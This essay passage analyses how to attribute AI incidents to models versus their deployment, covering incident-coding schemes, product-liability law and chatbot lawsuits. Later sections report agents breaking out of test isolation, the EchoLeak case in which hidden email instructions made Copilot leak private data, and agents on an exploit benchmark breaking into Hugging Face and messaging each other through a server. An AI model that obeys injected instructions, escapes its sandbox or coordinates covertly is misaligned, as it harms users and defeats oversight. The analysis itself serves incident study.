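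Incident databases are good evidence that a kind of failure exists. Recent entries in the AI Incident Database describe two American police officers who reportedly used Flock Safety's licence-plate readers to track a partner or an estranged wife. Nothing in the entries suggests that the readers malfunctioned, so the cases count against the claim that every incident comes from a defective model. In another entry, an AI system that transcribes medical appointments reportedly added a false statement about drug use to an Australian patient's record. A doctor might have caught the error, but the model is the obvious first place to look for its cause.

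Incident databases are much less useful for telling which kind of failure is more common. A rise in new entries need not mean a rise in incidents, because a case can be added years late. One of the police officers was arrested in 2022, but the database did not add the case until 2026. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have not settled how to count a failure that recurs, or one that harms many people through separate deployments of the same model. If a model gives the same dangerous advice in a thousand homes, a register could list one incident, which would make model defects look rare, or a thousand, which would make them look common.

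### One incident under two coding schemes

To count causes, researchers need a coding scheme, which is a set of categories with rules for applying them. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed one called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) to infer technical causes from public reports.

An annotator first records the system's purpose, such as translation, which news reports usually state. The annotator then uses earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose, together with expert knowledge, to infer how this one probably worked. Finally, the annotator infers what went wrong technically, for example that the training data represented some groups poorly. The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential".

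Pittaras and McGregor tried the scheme on 41 incidents, about 12 per cent of the database at the time. They marked 51 per cent of the labels as only potential, and assigned an average of 3.8 technical causes per incident. Using earlier incidents to fill gaps is reasonable when reports contain few technical details, but one wrong guess can then influence later ones. A pattern in the finished data could therefore come partly from the annotators' assumptions.

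The causal taxonomy in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Risk Repository covers different questions. A coder records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The taxonomy was designed to classify risks, but MIT's AI Incident Tracker also uses it for incidents.

The two schemes produce quite different descriptions of the Kenwood case, in which police handcuffed a student after a false gun alert. The descriptions also depend on which event the coder treats as decisive.

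| | Starting from the false detection | Starting from the principal's call |
|---|---|---|
| GMF: goal | Detecting weapons | Detecting weapons |
| GMF: technical failure | Perhaps training images too unlike this one (potential) | No suitable category |
| MIT: who acted | AI | Human |
| MIT: intent | Unintentional | Unintentional, on the principal's account |
| MIT: timing | After deployment | After deployment |

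GMF gives engineers possible technical causes to investigate, but it has no category for an overlooked cancellation message. Anyone who used it to count causes would therefore find only technical ones. Pittaras and McGregor accept that incidents usually have several kinds of cause, and they planned to add perspectives from other fields.

The MIT taxonomy's "human" category could mean the principal, the officials who set up the alerts or the police. Its "AI" category is just as vague, since it covers both a badly trained detector and a good one with its alert threshold set too low. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) criticizes these categories as too broad because they don't separate the algorithm, its developer and the organization that adopted it.

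The AI Incident Database hosts both schemes because its founders assumed that reasonable people could classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied either scheme to the whole database, so there is no complete count of causes.

### Which failures lead in the counts

The largest recent count of failure types, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,331 reported incidents in which someone under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Coders assigned each incident one primary failure, defined as the mechanism most directly involved in the harm.

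| Type of primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organizational and contextual deployment failures | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour and technical failures | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The most common single failure was "violation of contextual norms" (398 incidents), which means using a system where it breaks expectations about matters such as safety or suitability for a child's age. Malicious use (228) and failure to comply with rules or regulations (227) came next. Hallucination accounted for only 47. Jiao and colleagues conclude that harm to children is "overwhelmingly sociotechnical rather than merely model-internal".

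After an initial trial, two members of the team coded each incident independently, then discussed and settled their disagreements. In a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement on failure types before discussion was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. The coders often disagreed about whether to classify an incident as a violation of contextual norms or of regulations. Both categories are in the same row of the table, so row totals may be more reliable than totals for individual failures.

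A bigger problem is the boundary between the first row and the third. In 2023, Snap's chatbot My AI discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues class this as a violation of contextual norms, because Snap had put the chatbot in an app with many young users. Someone who favours the model-defect explanation could call a chatbot that talks to a child this way defective.

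If all 398 violations of contextual norms counted as model failures, the technical total would rise to 594 and the deployment total would fall to 381, reversing the result. Moving all of them would be too extreme, but the result depends heavily on how this one disputed category is classified.

The study also covers Kenwood, which it classes as a technical failure (poor reliability). This is debatable even under the study's own rule, because the principal's call was closer to the police response than the false detection was. Jiao and colleagues list the lack of "human confirmation" before an armed response as a contributing factor, but three people had reviewed and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. A school that relied on this entry might add a review step and still have no reliable way to stop the response after an alert is cancelled.

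Hadan and colleagues used thematic analysis, which groups recurring features of the reports into categories, to study 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC database. They identified 13 types of incident across four stages of an AI system's life. Organizational decisions and legal non-compliance were prominent causes. This supports the sociotechnical explanation, but the choice of incidents made the result more likely. Mishandling personal data often breaks the law, and the sample included cases under government investigation even when nobody had confirmed any harm.

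*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 499 generative AI incidents. Most were associated with failures in how people used the AI.

Agreement among the three studies is some evidence for the sociotechnical explanation, but they drew on overlapping registers with similar biases. Reporters can usually find out what a user or a school did, but not how a developer trained the model. A count based on news reports may therefore include more failures of use simply because they are easier to see.

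Finding a failure and a harm in the same incident does not show that one caused the other. Jiao and colleagues found 146 incidents in which the main failure was excessive reliance on an AI or a misleadingly human-like design, and 49 of these involved psychological harm. They describe their pairings of failure and harm as "documented association, not causal mechanism". The design may have caused the harm, but unhappy children may also be more likely to seek out a chatbot for company. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need data on similar children who used the same product without harm, or who never used it.

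### Evidence that outsiders lack

Sidhu and colleagues describe the records an investigator needs to explain an incident. Technical records include what users asked, what an AI agent did, and any changes to its task or permissions. Organizational records include design changes after release, the safeguards in place, and who could approve a decision or raise a concern. News reports seldom contain either kind.

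The Kenwood inquiry shows the value of such access, because the explanation for the missed cancellation came from an interview with the principal. Testing the same software on the original footage might also have settled the dispute about what triggered the detector.

Developers could fill some of these gaps, but they rarely do so publicly. Allmendinger and colleagues could match 1,901 incidents with company filings from before and after the event, and the companies involved had reported only 33 of these incidents themselves. Public reports contain more information about how companies and officials respond to harm, which *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examines.

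In one study, filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rarely disclosed specific AI incidents, even though listed companies can face legal liability for misleading statements in them. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, traced 307 incidents involving 21 listed companies into later filings. They could identify the incident itself in only four cases. Counting direct legal consequences, such as a lawsuit, raised the total to seven, which left 97.7 per cent undisclosed. For 278 of the other 300, the filings contained only general warnings about a similar technology or a similar harm.

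This doesn't prove that companies were hiding anything. SEC rules require them to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and one wrong answer from a chatbot may not affect a large company's finances. Chincholikar and Chawla caution that their findings do not establish what managers intended.

The same rule makes filings a biased source for comparing the two explanations. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether filings mentioned the general type of risk behind each incident, even if not the incident itself. Filings mentioned it for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2 per cent of harms such as disinformation and concentrated power. Someone relying on filings would therefore see mostly technical problems, because companies have more financial reason to mention them.

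METR's 44 incidents and Paul and Nandy's 150 are better documented, but neither collection is a representative sample, so neither reliably shows how common each cause is.

Official reporting may help identify causes, depending on the questions in the forms. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" and leaves definite root causes to a final report. That wording could lead a company to focus on technical faults. The OECD's proposed framework includes a question about whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with options such as human error and excessive reliance on the system. But even good reports may not help outside researchers, because under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public.

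### Data that could separate the explanations

Even with complete reports, a register of harmful incidents would leave out errors that people caught in time. For example, if a detector raises a false alarm and staff stop the response, there is usually no news story. If staff fail to stop it, there may be a story that includes both the false alarm and their failure. A researcher who reads only such stories can't tell how often either failure occurs without the other.

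A more useful dataset would include every false alarm and what happened next. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 false alarms a year in a school district, and 2 per cent of them, or 20, lead to an armed police response. If nothing else changed, a detector with half as many false alarms would reduce that number to ten, and so would a procedure that halved the share leading to an armed response.

Comparing many districts could show whether detectors or response procedures explain more of the difference in harm. The choice of detector would explain most of it if false-alarm rates differed tenfold between detectors but districts with the same detector had similar rates of armed response. Procedures would explain more if detectors performed much alike but some districts stopped nearly every mistaken response. The comparison could still mislead if careful districts also bought better detectors. The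 best evidence would come from districts that changed only the detector or only the procedure, ideally with the changes assigned at random.

For a single incident, investigators would need the exact version of the model and the input it received. They could then run the same input through another model, or through the same model with different settings, to see whether the error recurred. They could use message logs and interviews to assess whether a different procedure would have stopped the harm. For AI agents, they would also need a record of the tools and permissions each agent had at the time.

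According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody yet collects near misses from AI systems systematically, as some other high-risk fields do. Automated monitoring would not capture every near miss. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. More detailed logs would also contain more of users' private conversations, and removing names may not protect users, because attackers can sometimes still identify them.

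## What counts as a defect in a general-purpose model

Even complete records wouldn't settle whether the model behind Snap's chatbot was defective or was adequate but used in the wrong app. People may agree on what the chatbot told teenagers and disagree only about what makes a model defective.

Engineers can usually say what counts as a defect in a brake. A brake has one purpose, and its maker can state in advance how far a car of a given weight should travel before it stops. An inspector can measure the stopping distance and compare it with that figure, or with the distances for other brakes from the same factory.

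A general-purpose model has no such figure. Its developer sells it for writing, programming, conversation and uses that customers haven't thought of yet. A novelist may be pleased with an invented court case that would get a lawyer into trouble. Models also fail at some rate, so a single bad answer is weak evidence of whether the product as a whole is acceptable. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If each asked one question and one answer in a million was dangerous, more than 300 people a week would get dangerous advice, even though the product was almost always safe.

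### Four standards

One possible standard is that a product is defective if it departs from its maker's specification. A cracked brake fails this standard. Copies of a model are normally identical, so a single faulty copy is rare. But the standard could also apply to behaviour, if a developer wrote down how a model should act and training failed to produce that behaviour.

Under a standard of advertised function, a system is defective if it does not do what its seller promised. This standard is useful for a narrow product such as a gun detector, and a system that does not work at all clearly fails it. But the seller of a general-purpose model promises something vaguer, and can weaken the promise by warning that answers may be wrong.

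A standard of reasonable expectations protects people who never read the warning. It is harder to apply to chatbots than to brakes, because people have used chatbots for only a few years and expect different things from them. Expectations also change. Once everyone knows that chatbots invent citations, an invented citation may no longer count as a defect, although it does just as much harm. A standard based on what users are entitled to expect avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide what they are entitled to.

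The remaining standard is whether a safer design was feasible. A product fails if its maker could have made it less dangerous at a reasonable cost and without losing too much of its usefulness. This standard suits general-purpose models best because it doesn't require a product to have a single purpose. But applying it means weighing unlike things, such as fewer dangerous answers against more refusals of harmless questions. The result also depends on what counts as part of the design. A developer might prevent a harm by retraining the model, filtering its answers or removing a feature such as memory, but only retraining changes the model itself.

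### Three hard examples

The standards give different results for a citation the model invented, a harmful answer a user obtained by deliberately manipulating it, and flattery that users like.

| Standard | False citation | Answer obtained by manipulation | Flattery that users like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from a specification | Defect if the specification requires accuracy | Defect if the specification forbids the answer | Defect if the specification forbids flattery |
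| Failure at the advertised function | Defect in a legal research tool, doubtful in a chatbot with a clear warning | Defect only if the seller promised strong safeguards | Defect only if the seller promised honest or reliable advice |
| Reasonable expectations | Depends on whether users know that they must check | Depends on how easy the manipulation was | Disputed, because many users are satisfied |
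| Safer feasible design | Often a defect, because software can check whether a case exists | Depends on how many harmless requests a stricter model would refuse | Probably a defect if less flattery would prevent serious harm |

A false legal citation can be a product defect even if, as a developer might argue, language models inevitably make things up. A finished product can respond that it has no answer, or look up each case in a legal database before showing it to the user. A lookup would catch most invented cases, though not a real case that the model describes wrongly. A lawyer who files the citation unchecked is careless, but that doesn't remove the defect in the product.

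Manipulation is hard to classify because the effort it takes matters. Suppose one person spends three days disguising a request for weapon instructions, and another gets the same instructions by adding "this is for a novel". Both answers break a rule against giving such instructions, so both depart from the specification. Yet most people would judge the model more harshly in the second case, just as they would blame a lock that opens with a paper clip more than one that takes an expert a day to pick. Testers could measure the time and skill an attack requires and compare the result with those for rival models. The standard of reasonable expectations also needs some adjustment here. The victim of an attack may never have used the model, so the standard should be the protection that the public can reasonably expect.

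Flattery is the hardest example because users may rate a chatbot highly and return to it often when it praises their ideas. This is harmless for most of them, but a person with paranoid delusions can be seriously harmed if a chatbot affirms those delusions. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of safety. A less flattering design is evidently feasible, since OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. Whether a product without such a design is defective depends on how one weighs severe harm to a few people against mild enjoyment for many.

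### American and European law

Product liability in the United States is mainly a matter of state law, and courts generally recognize three kinds of defect. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, gave influential definitions in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998). A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and omitting that design makes the product not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced or avoided those risks, and omitting them makes the product not reasonably safe.

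States apply these ideas differently. California law includes both the expectations standard and a version of the safer-design standard. A plaintiff there can prove a design defect by showing that a product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

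A manufacturer can sell a product that is less safe than the best one it could develop. On 3 August 2026, California's Supreme Court ruled in favour of the drug company Gilead, which HIV patients had accused of negligently delaying a safer alternative to the drug they took. The patients conceded that the drug they took was not defective. Mondaq's *No Defect, No Duty* reports the court's view that a manufacturer's duty is generally limited to making and marketing products "that are free from defects". If other courts apply this reasoning to chatbots, cases will depend largely on whether the chatbot that the plaintiff used was defective.

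Claims about advertising often fall under consumer protection law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over allegedly unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". This is the standard of advertised function, but that function is so broad that bad tax advice and encouragement of suicide can both count as failures. The states also cite flattery as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

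The European Union has a single definition. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take all circumstances into account, including:

- the product's presentation and characteristics, such as its labelling, design and instructions
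- its reasonably foreseeable use
- the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release
- the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it
- the time when it went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it, the time when that control ended
- relevant safety requirements, including those for cybersecurity
- any recall or other safety intervention
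- the specific needs of the users for whom the maker intended it
- for a product meant to prevent damage, any failure to do so.

Several of these factors apply well to AI. A developer that keeps updating a chatbot still controls it, so the developer can't easily argue that a flaw arose after the sale. A company that designs a chatbot for teenagers has to consider what teenagers need. The directive also has a rule, similar to the one in the Gilead case, that a product is not defective merely because a better one is or becomes available.

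The directive replaces one from 1985 and expressly covers software. According to the European Parliament's summary, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software as a service among the products covered. But the directive compensates people only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. A lawyer fined over a false citation could not use it to recover the fine, however defective the model was.

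### *Garcia*, *Raine* and the AI LEAD Act

American courts are still working out whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent a lot of time talking to a chatbot on the company's app, Character.AI. On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

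Judge Anne Conway accepted that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas or expressions in it. She was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so she did not find the app defective. Her distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a harmful design feature such as flattery reaches the user as words. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defendants' side, describes the question as still open.

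No court will decide the merits of Garcia's claims unless a party reopens the case. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle it and four other cases, and Conway dismissed it in January 2026, according to The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* adds that the parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

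Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their teenage son, Adam, alleging defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and unfair competition. Their case uses two of the standards. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. They also say that a safer design was available. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their argument that OpenAI could have stopped conversations about self-harm with the technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material.

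The case has not reached a verdict. On 3 February 2026, a judge grouped it with 11 others against OpenAI despite the Raines' opposition. The judge also paused all 12 cases until a coordinating trial judge was in place, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported on 1 December 2026 that families were still finding out whether the company can be held legally responsible.

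Lawyers for seven of the other plaintiffs listed features they consider defective, including flattery, human-like mannerisms, a memory that stores intimate details, and constant availability. Flattery comes largely from training, but memory and availability belong to the AI system around the model. A verdict for the families could therefore establish that ChatGPT was a defective product without showing that its model was the main cause of a death.

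OpenAI denies that it sells a product. In the San Francisco cases it has called ChatGPT a "software based service", and product liability traditionally does not apply to services. In Florida, where victims' families and survivors are suing over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it similarly argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one" (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

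Congress could end this argument by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The act would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. It still needed support when McCarty wrote *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* in January 2026. Members of Congress have since made other proposals, including a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March. The draft would spare plaintiffs from proving that a reasonable alternative existed if a design was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026).

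By September, Hawley was also promising a different bill. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that the bill would make companies liable for what their AI agents do if they designed the agents recklessly. Unlike a defect, which is a property of the product, recklessness describes the company's conduct. A court applying Hawley's rule would therefore spend more time on the company's decisions and what its managers knew. Sociotechnical explanations also rely on this evidence.

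### Behaviour documents as specifications

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These seem to supply the missing specification for a general-purpose model, because the developer writes them before any particular harm occurs, anyone can read them, and testers can check many of the rules. For example, the Model Spec has a rule against flattering users, so an analyst could call flattery a defect without proving that users dislike it.

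Published specifications for model behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, are less precise than engineering specifications. A brake can be tested against a stated stopping distance, but a model may have to respect a user's wishes and also protect that user from harm, and reasonable people will disagree about how it should balance the two. OpenAI has acknowledged that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. If every departure were a manufacturing defect, OpenAI could be liable for any resulting injury, however carefully it had trained the model. Courts may be reluctant to go that far, particularly since every copy of the model has the same tendency, which makes the flaw look more like a design defect.

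A more basic objection is that if a defect is a departure from the developer's published rules, the developer decides what counts as a defect. If it deleted its rule against giving medical advice, the same dangerous advice would no longer be a defect, and if it published no rules, nothing its model did would count as one.

In a lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a 25-day schedule for stopping her seizure medication and urged her to keep it from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK, users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text in OpenAI's Model Spec, but the document gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. If Wan's requests could override that guidance, ChatGPT may have complied with the Model Spec while helping her stop her treatment. The allegations are unproven,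 and OpenAI had not answered them in court when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

The family's lawyers therefore use the Model Spec in another way, to argue that a safer design was feasible. They say the copyright rule proves OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Software can compare an answer with a known text, but it is harder to separate a dangerous plan for stopping a drug from useful advice about a missed dose. The copyright rule shows that OpenAI can set firm limits, but not how much useful medical information a similar limit would block.

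OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that the company has since discontinued the model Wan used. Under either the EU rule or the reasoning in the Gilead case, a safer successor would not by itself prove the old model defective. The family would have a stronger case by showing that OpenAI could have added the safeguard before she died.

The objection about self-defined defects is strongest if courts treat the documents as the only standard. Courts could instead count a departure from the documents against the developer without treating compliance as a defence. Product law already works roughly this way, because a car that matches its blueprint can still have a defective design. But companies might respond by publishing vaguer rules or none. Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to publish rules on certain subjects, such as self-harm and medication, and by setting minimum standards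 for their content.

### Disputes that depend on the standard

Some arguments about the cause of an incident would end if both sides used the same standard. After the incident at Kenwood, Omnilert could say that its gun detector had worked as intended, and Councilman Izzy Patoka could say that the AI system had failed completely, without disagreeing about any fact. Omnilert was comparing the detector with its specification, which allows some false alerts, while Patoka was probably comparing it with what the public expects from a product that is supposed to recognize guns.

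The dispute over Snap's chatbot is similar. People who think a general-purpose model should be safe for any likely user will blame the model for what it discussed with teenagers, while those who think it only has to suit the adults its developer designed it for will blame Snap for putting the model in its app. The same applies to arguments about whether hallucination is a defect or a known limitation that customers should manage.

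Two analysts could agree that excessive flattery is a defect and still disagree about whether a less flattering chatbot would have prevented a particular death. The answer depends on the person's history, what the chatbot told them and what else was happening in their life. The analysts could also agree that a citation tool was defective but disagree about whether the lawyer who used it would have checked its answers if her firm had given her more time.

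## How to apportion cause between a model and its setting

When a citation tool invents a case and a hurried lawyer files it unchecked, both contribute to the false filing. People then want to know how much each contributed, preferably as a percentage. For many AI incidents there is no such figure, because the harm comes from a combination and neither part would have produced it alone. (The "setting" here includes the rest of the AI system as well as the deployment context.)

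### Shares that add up to 198 per cent

Suppose a company runs an AI agent thousands of times. The model has a risky trait, such as a tendency to stray outside its task when it gets stuck, and the safeguard meant to contain that trait is weak. The table gives invented figures for incidents per 1,000 runs.

| | Weak safeguard | Strong safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **Model with the risky trait** | 10 | 0.1 |
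| **Model without it** | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Retraining the model to remove the trait would cut incidents from 10 to 0.1, a reduction of 99 per cent. Strengthening the safeguard would also prevent 99 per cent. These reductions cannot measure how much of the cause belongs to the model and how much to the setting, because they add up to 198 per cent.

Both calculations are correct because they count the same incidents, the 99 out of every 100 that needed both the trait and the weak safeguard. After the company makes either change, the other prevents no further incidents. A developer may therefore be right to report that a better safeguard would have prevented 99 per cent of incidents, but it doesn't follow that the model caused only 1 per cent.

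Phenylketonuria, an inherited condition, is a well-known example from medicine. Children who have it can't properly break down one component of ordinary protein, so it builds up and damages the brain. A special diet started soon after birth largely prevents the damage. One could truthfully attribute all of the damage to the genes or all of it to an ordinary diet.

Percentages make sense when effects add together. If the trait alone caused 6 incidents per 1,000 runs, the weak safeguard alone caused 4, and the two together caused 10, the company could fairly attribute 60 per cent of the incidents to the model. Retraining would then prevent 6 incidents per 1,000 runs whether or not the company also improved the safeguard.

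A formula can make the shares add up to 100 per cent even when the effects don't add. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the number of incidents each change prevents over every order in which the company could make the changes. In the table, whichever change comes first prevents 9.9 incidents and the other prevents none, so each gets an average of 4.95, or half the total. But a manager who took this as a forecast would expect retraining alone to prevent half of the incidents, when it would prevent nearly all of them.

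Comparing companies can mislead in a different way. In an industry where every company's model had the risky trait and only the safeguards varied, safeguards would explain all the differences in incident rates. In an industry where every safeguard was weak and only some models had the trait, the models would explain all the differences, even though incidents would arise in the same way as in the first.

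### Degree of responsibility

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of a factor's responsibility for a single event in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They count the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that factor to decide the outcome. If that number is *k*, the factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1).

Voting is their simplest example. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before one person's vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

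If an incident needed both the risky trait and the weak safeguard, each has a degree of 1. The degrees don't have to add up to 1 because they aren't shares. If the weak safeguard consists of three unlocked exits and the agent tries them all at once, the company would have had to lock all three to stop it. Each exit then has a degree of 1/3, while the trait still has a degree of 1. But an analyst who treats the three exits as a single factor, "poor isolation", would give that factor a degree of 1. The model can therefore look more responsible than any part of the setting just because the analyst divided the setting into more parts.

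The measure also counts every change equally, although locking an exit might take an afternoon and retraining a model might take months. It ignores what people knew, which Chockler and Halpern account for with a separate measure, the degree of blame. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none knows who it is. The one with live bullets is fully responsible for the death, while each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

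### Why people still name one cause

In ordinary speech, people usually pick one factor and call it "the cause". *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, examines this habit. People tend to choose the abnormal condition. After a house fire, they blame a dropped cigarette and not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. But if oxygen leaks into a factory process that normally excludes it and a fire starts, they blame the oxygen.

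Hart and Honoré thought that when people trace the cause of a harm, they tend to stop at a deliberate human act. They blame a poisoning on the poisoner, not the shop that sold the poison. It is unclear how this applies to an AI agent. Someone who thinks of the agent as an actor may stop at what it did, while someone who thinks of it as a tool will go on to ask about the people who ran it.

In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe discuss an experiment about a receptionist's pens. Administrative staff may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One day an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when she needs to take a message. Participants mostly said that the professor caused the problem. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that judging causes this way is useful because the abnormal factor is often a suitable one to change.

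People also choose as causes the factors they can change themselves. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the philosopher R. G. Collingwood gave the example of a car that overturns on a bend. The driver says the cause was taking the bend too fast, the county surveyor points to the road surface, and the manufacturer points to the car's design. All three can be right, and each has learned something different to do next time.

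Much the same happens when AI agents break out of a test. A security engineer expects attackers to try every way in, so the flaw that let the agent out seems abnormal. An alignment researcher expects all software to have some security flaws, and finds it abnormal that an agent with an unrelated task went looking for them. The two could agree on every fact and on what each remedy would achieve, and still disagree about the cause.

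### Changing one thing at a time

An investigator can learn more by rerunning the events, first with a different model in the same setting, then with the original model in a different setting. The investigator should also repeat the original combination, to confirm that it still fails, and try changing both together. The table of invented figures shows these four conditions. If only the original combination fails often, the two factors interact. If the original model fails in both settings and its replacement in neither, the model matters more than the setting among the models and settings tested.

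The choice of replacement affects the result. An older model might stay behind a weak barrier only because it can't get out, which is little evidence of the newer model's tendency to try. A copy of the same model from before the suspect training would be a better comparison. When testing the setting, an investigator who changes the prompt and the monitoring together can't tell which made the difference.

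Testers need many runs to detect rare failures. If an incident occurs in 10 of every 1,000 runs, there is a 37 per cent chance that a test of 100 runs will include none. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per 1,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without an incident. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which they are not if one agent can leave behind something that another finds. Testers should therefore restore every shared system between runs, or treat a whole group of agents as one run.

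### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Before changing anything, investigators need a list of factors that might have contributed to the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers one, based partly on methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data, its learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use. They include an unclear task, a tool with too much access, and a web page with false information. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action, or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour, without assuming that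 agents think as people do.

In the framework, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the most immediate cause of the harm. The framework therefore doesn't divide incidents between the model and its setting. A standing instruction is a system factor even though it is outside the model, and a cognitive error may result from a flaw in training, a misleading document or both. Ezell and colleagues accept that some factors fit more than one category, and recommend choosing the one that best helps people find a remedy.

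Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information. The email was a contextual factor, and Copilot's failure to filter it was a system factor. The cognitive error is harder to identify. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These failures could need different corrections, and Ezell and colleagues say telling them apart would require unpublished records such as the model's reasoning text.

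Even within training, causes can interact. OpenAI said that several changes in its GPT-4o update had each looked beneficial but may have combined to make the model excessively flattering. An investigator who tested each change separately could have missed the combined effect.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but they used the server that supplied their software to post messages to each other.

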